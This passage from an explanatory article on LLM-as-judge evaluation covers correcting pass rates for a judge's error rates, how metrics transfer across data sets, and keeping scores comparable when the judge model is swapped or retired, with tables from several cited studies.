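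A new judge has its own error rates, so the team has to estimate them again. Suppose Verint moves its metric to a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20. If 71% of the internal answers are correct, this judge passes 73% of all the answers. Correcting that figure with the old judge's rates gives 67%, an apparent drop of 4 points in a system that has not changed. The team can estimate the new rates by having the new judge grade the answers that people have already rated. Fiedler notes that practical guides already recommend doing this when the judge changes.

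The rates can also depend on whose answers the judge is grading. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the proportion of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler tested that condition with exam questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured the judge's quality by TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one:

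| Judge | Subject | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.181 | 0.528 |

Gemma 4 31B was the better judge throughout, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen's. TPR − FPR is also the denominator of the correction, so at a value of 0.094, a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of almost 11 points in the corrected rate. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model.

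He found another method, PPI++, more stable for weak judges. It starts with the pass rate people gave to the model's answers they rated, then adds part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on new answers and its pass rate on the rated ones. However, it generally needs human ratings for every model being compared.

### When old ratings no longer apply

Human ratings describe the outputs, so they remain valid when the judge changes, but they can become outdated when the outputs change. For example, if a team also replaces the model that writes its product descriptions, the old ratings may cover descriptions that quoted bad reviews, while the new descriptions invent features. The team could still use the old ratings to check whether the new judge detects quoted bad reviews, but it would need new ratings to check whether the judge detects invented features.

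A metric can fail on new data even if nothing in the metric has changed. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic metrics that check whether a source supports a sentence in an AI-written answer. They used four data sets with human labels, which together form one benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one, where 0.5 is guessing. The table shows three of the eight metrics:

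| Metric | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (a network trained to detect whether one text implies another) | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 |
| MiniCheck (a network built for checking claims) | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 |
| Best of the eight | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.618 |

The NLI metric was the best of the eight metrics on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but no better than guessing on the long answers in LFQA. The ranking of the metrics nearly reversed between the two sets, with a tau of −0.64.

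Ding and colleagues also tested how well a metric chosen on some data sets works on a new one. They held out each of four data sets in turn and picked the metric with the best average on the other three. With AttributedQA held out, this rule selects BERTScore, which reaches 0.692 there when 0.904 was possible. The average loss over the four sets was 0.172. Using MiniCheck everywhere would have cut the average loss to 0.044, but a team could not have known that without labels from all four.

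An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92, but it was not always the best and cost about 100 times as much. It also returned no usable score for 15% of the sampled items. The audit by Ding and colleagues shows why a team needs to test on its own data, even when results on someone else's data, including those from a judge swap, are encouraging. The audit does not measure a transfer gap, because Ding and colleagues changed the data and not the judge.

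A second model also cannot replace the human raters. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 of the items, their labels agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47).

### Keeping scores comparable over time

Even a successful change of judge interrupts a series of scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply the same rubrics to the reports of three AI research tools:

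| Tool | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

If a team had switched its judge from Sonnet to Gemini Flash between two quarterly reports, OpenAI's tool would have appeared to improve by 0.151 even if the tool itself had not changed. Subtracting a constant would not make the two reports comparable, because the difference between the judges varies by tool. The judges ranked the three tools in the same order, but the lead of Gemini's tool over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Sonnet.

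Swapping and reoptimising both break the comparison with earlier scores. After a swap, the criteria stay the same, but the new judge may apply them more or less strictly. Reoptimising can change the criteria too, so a higher score may mean that the metric now rewards something else. A refit can bring the scores back to the scale of the human ratings, but the scores of individual outputs will still change.

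The remedy is to store the outputs and score them with both metrics. Suppose version 2 of a chatbot scored 0.72 on the old metric and version 3 scores 0.69 on the new one. Version 3 appears worse. The team then runs the new metric on version 2's stored answers to the same questions and gets 0.64, so version 3 has improved by 0.05 on the new metric. If rescoring everything is too expensive, a random sample of outputs from each version will do. The team should also score version 3 with the old metric before its judge model is retired, to check whether both metrics show an improvement.

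*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends running the old and new models side by side on a fixed, version-controlled set of test cases, with pass criteria set for each application. It warns that the two versions may not be available in the same region at the same time, so a team should check this before planning an overlap.

The judge has to stay the same between planned changes. Some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a different model. According to Google Cloud, an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model, so the judge can change even if nobody edits the metric. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, refers to one version until that version is retired.

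A new model may not support the settings used with the old one. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and the October 2026 version of its API removes the setting. A metric that sets the temperature to 0 to make its scores more repeatable therefore cannot keep that setting with these models. The team should score the same outputs several times with the new judge to see how much its scores vary.

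To explain a shift in scores later, a team needs a record of everything that produced them: the exact model name and date, the settings, prompts, rubrics, examples, parser and weights, and the rules the human raters followed. Autorubric saves the seed for its random choices, such as the order of answer options, in a file with each experiment, so a rerun repeats those choices, although the model's replies may still differ. Rao and Callison-Burch state which release of the software their paper describes, and that they ran the experiments with earlier configurations.

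The record should include the judge's raw replies and should not exist only on a provider's platform. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down its hosted evaluation tools and stored prompts on November 30, 2026, and has told customers to move their prompts into their own code.
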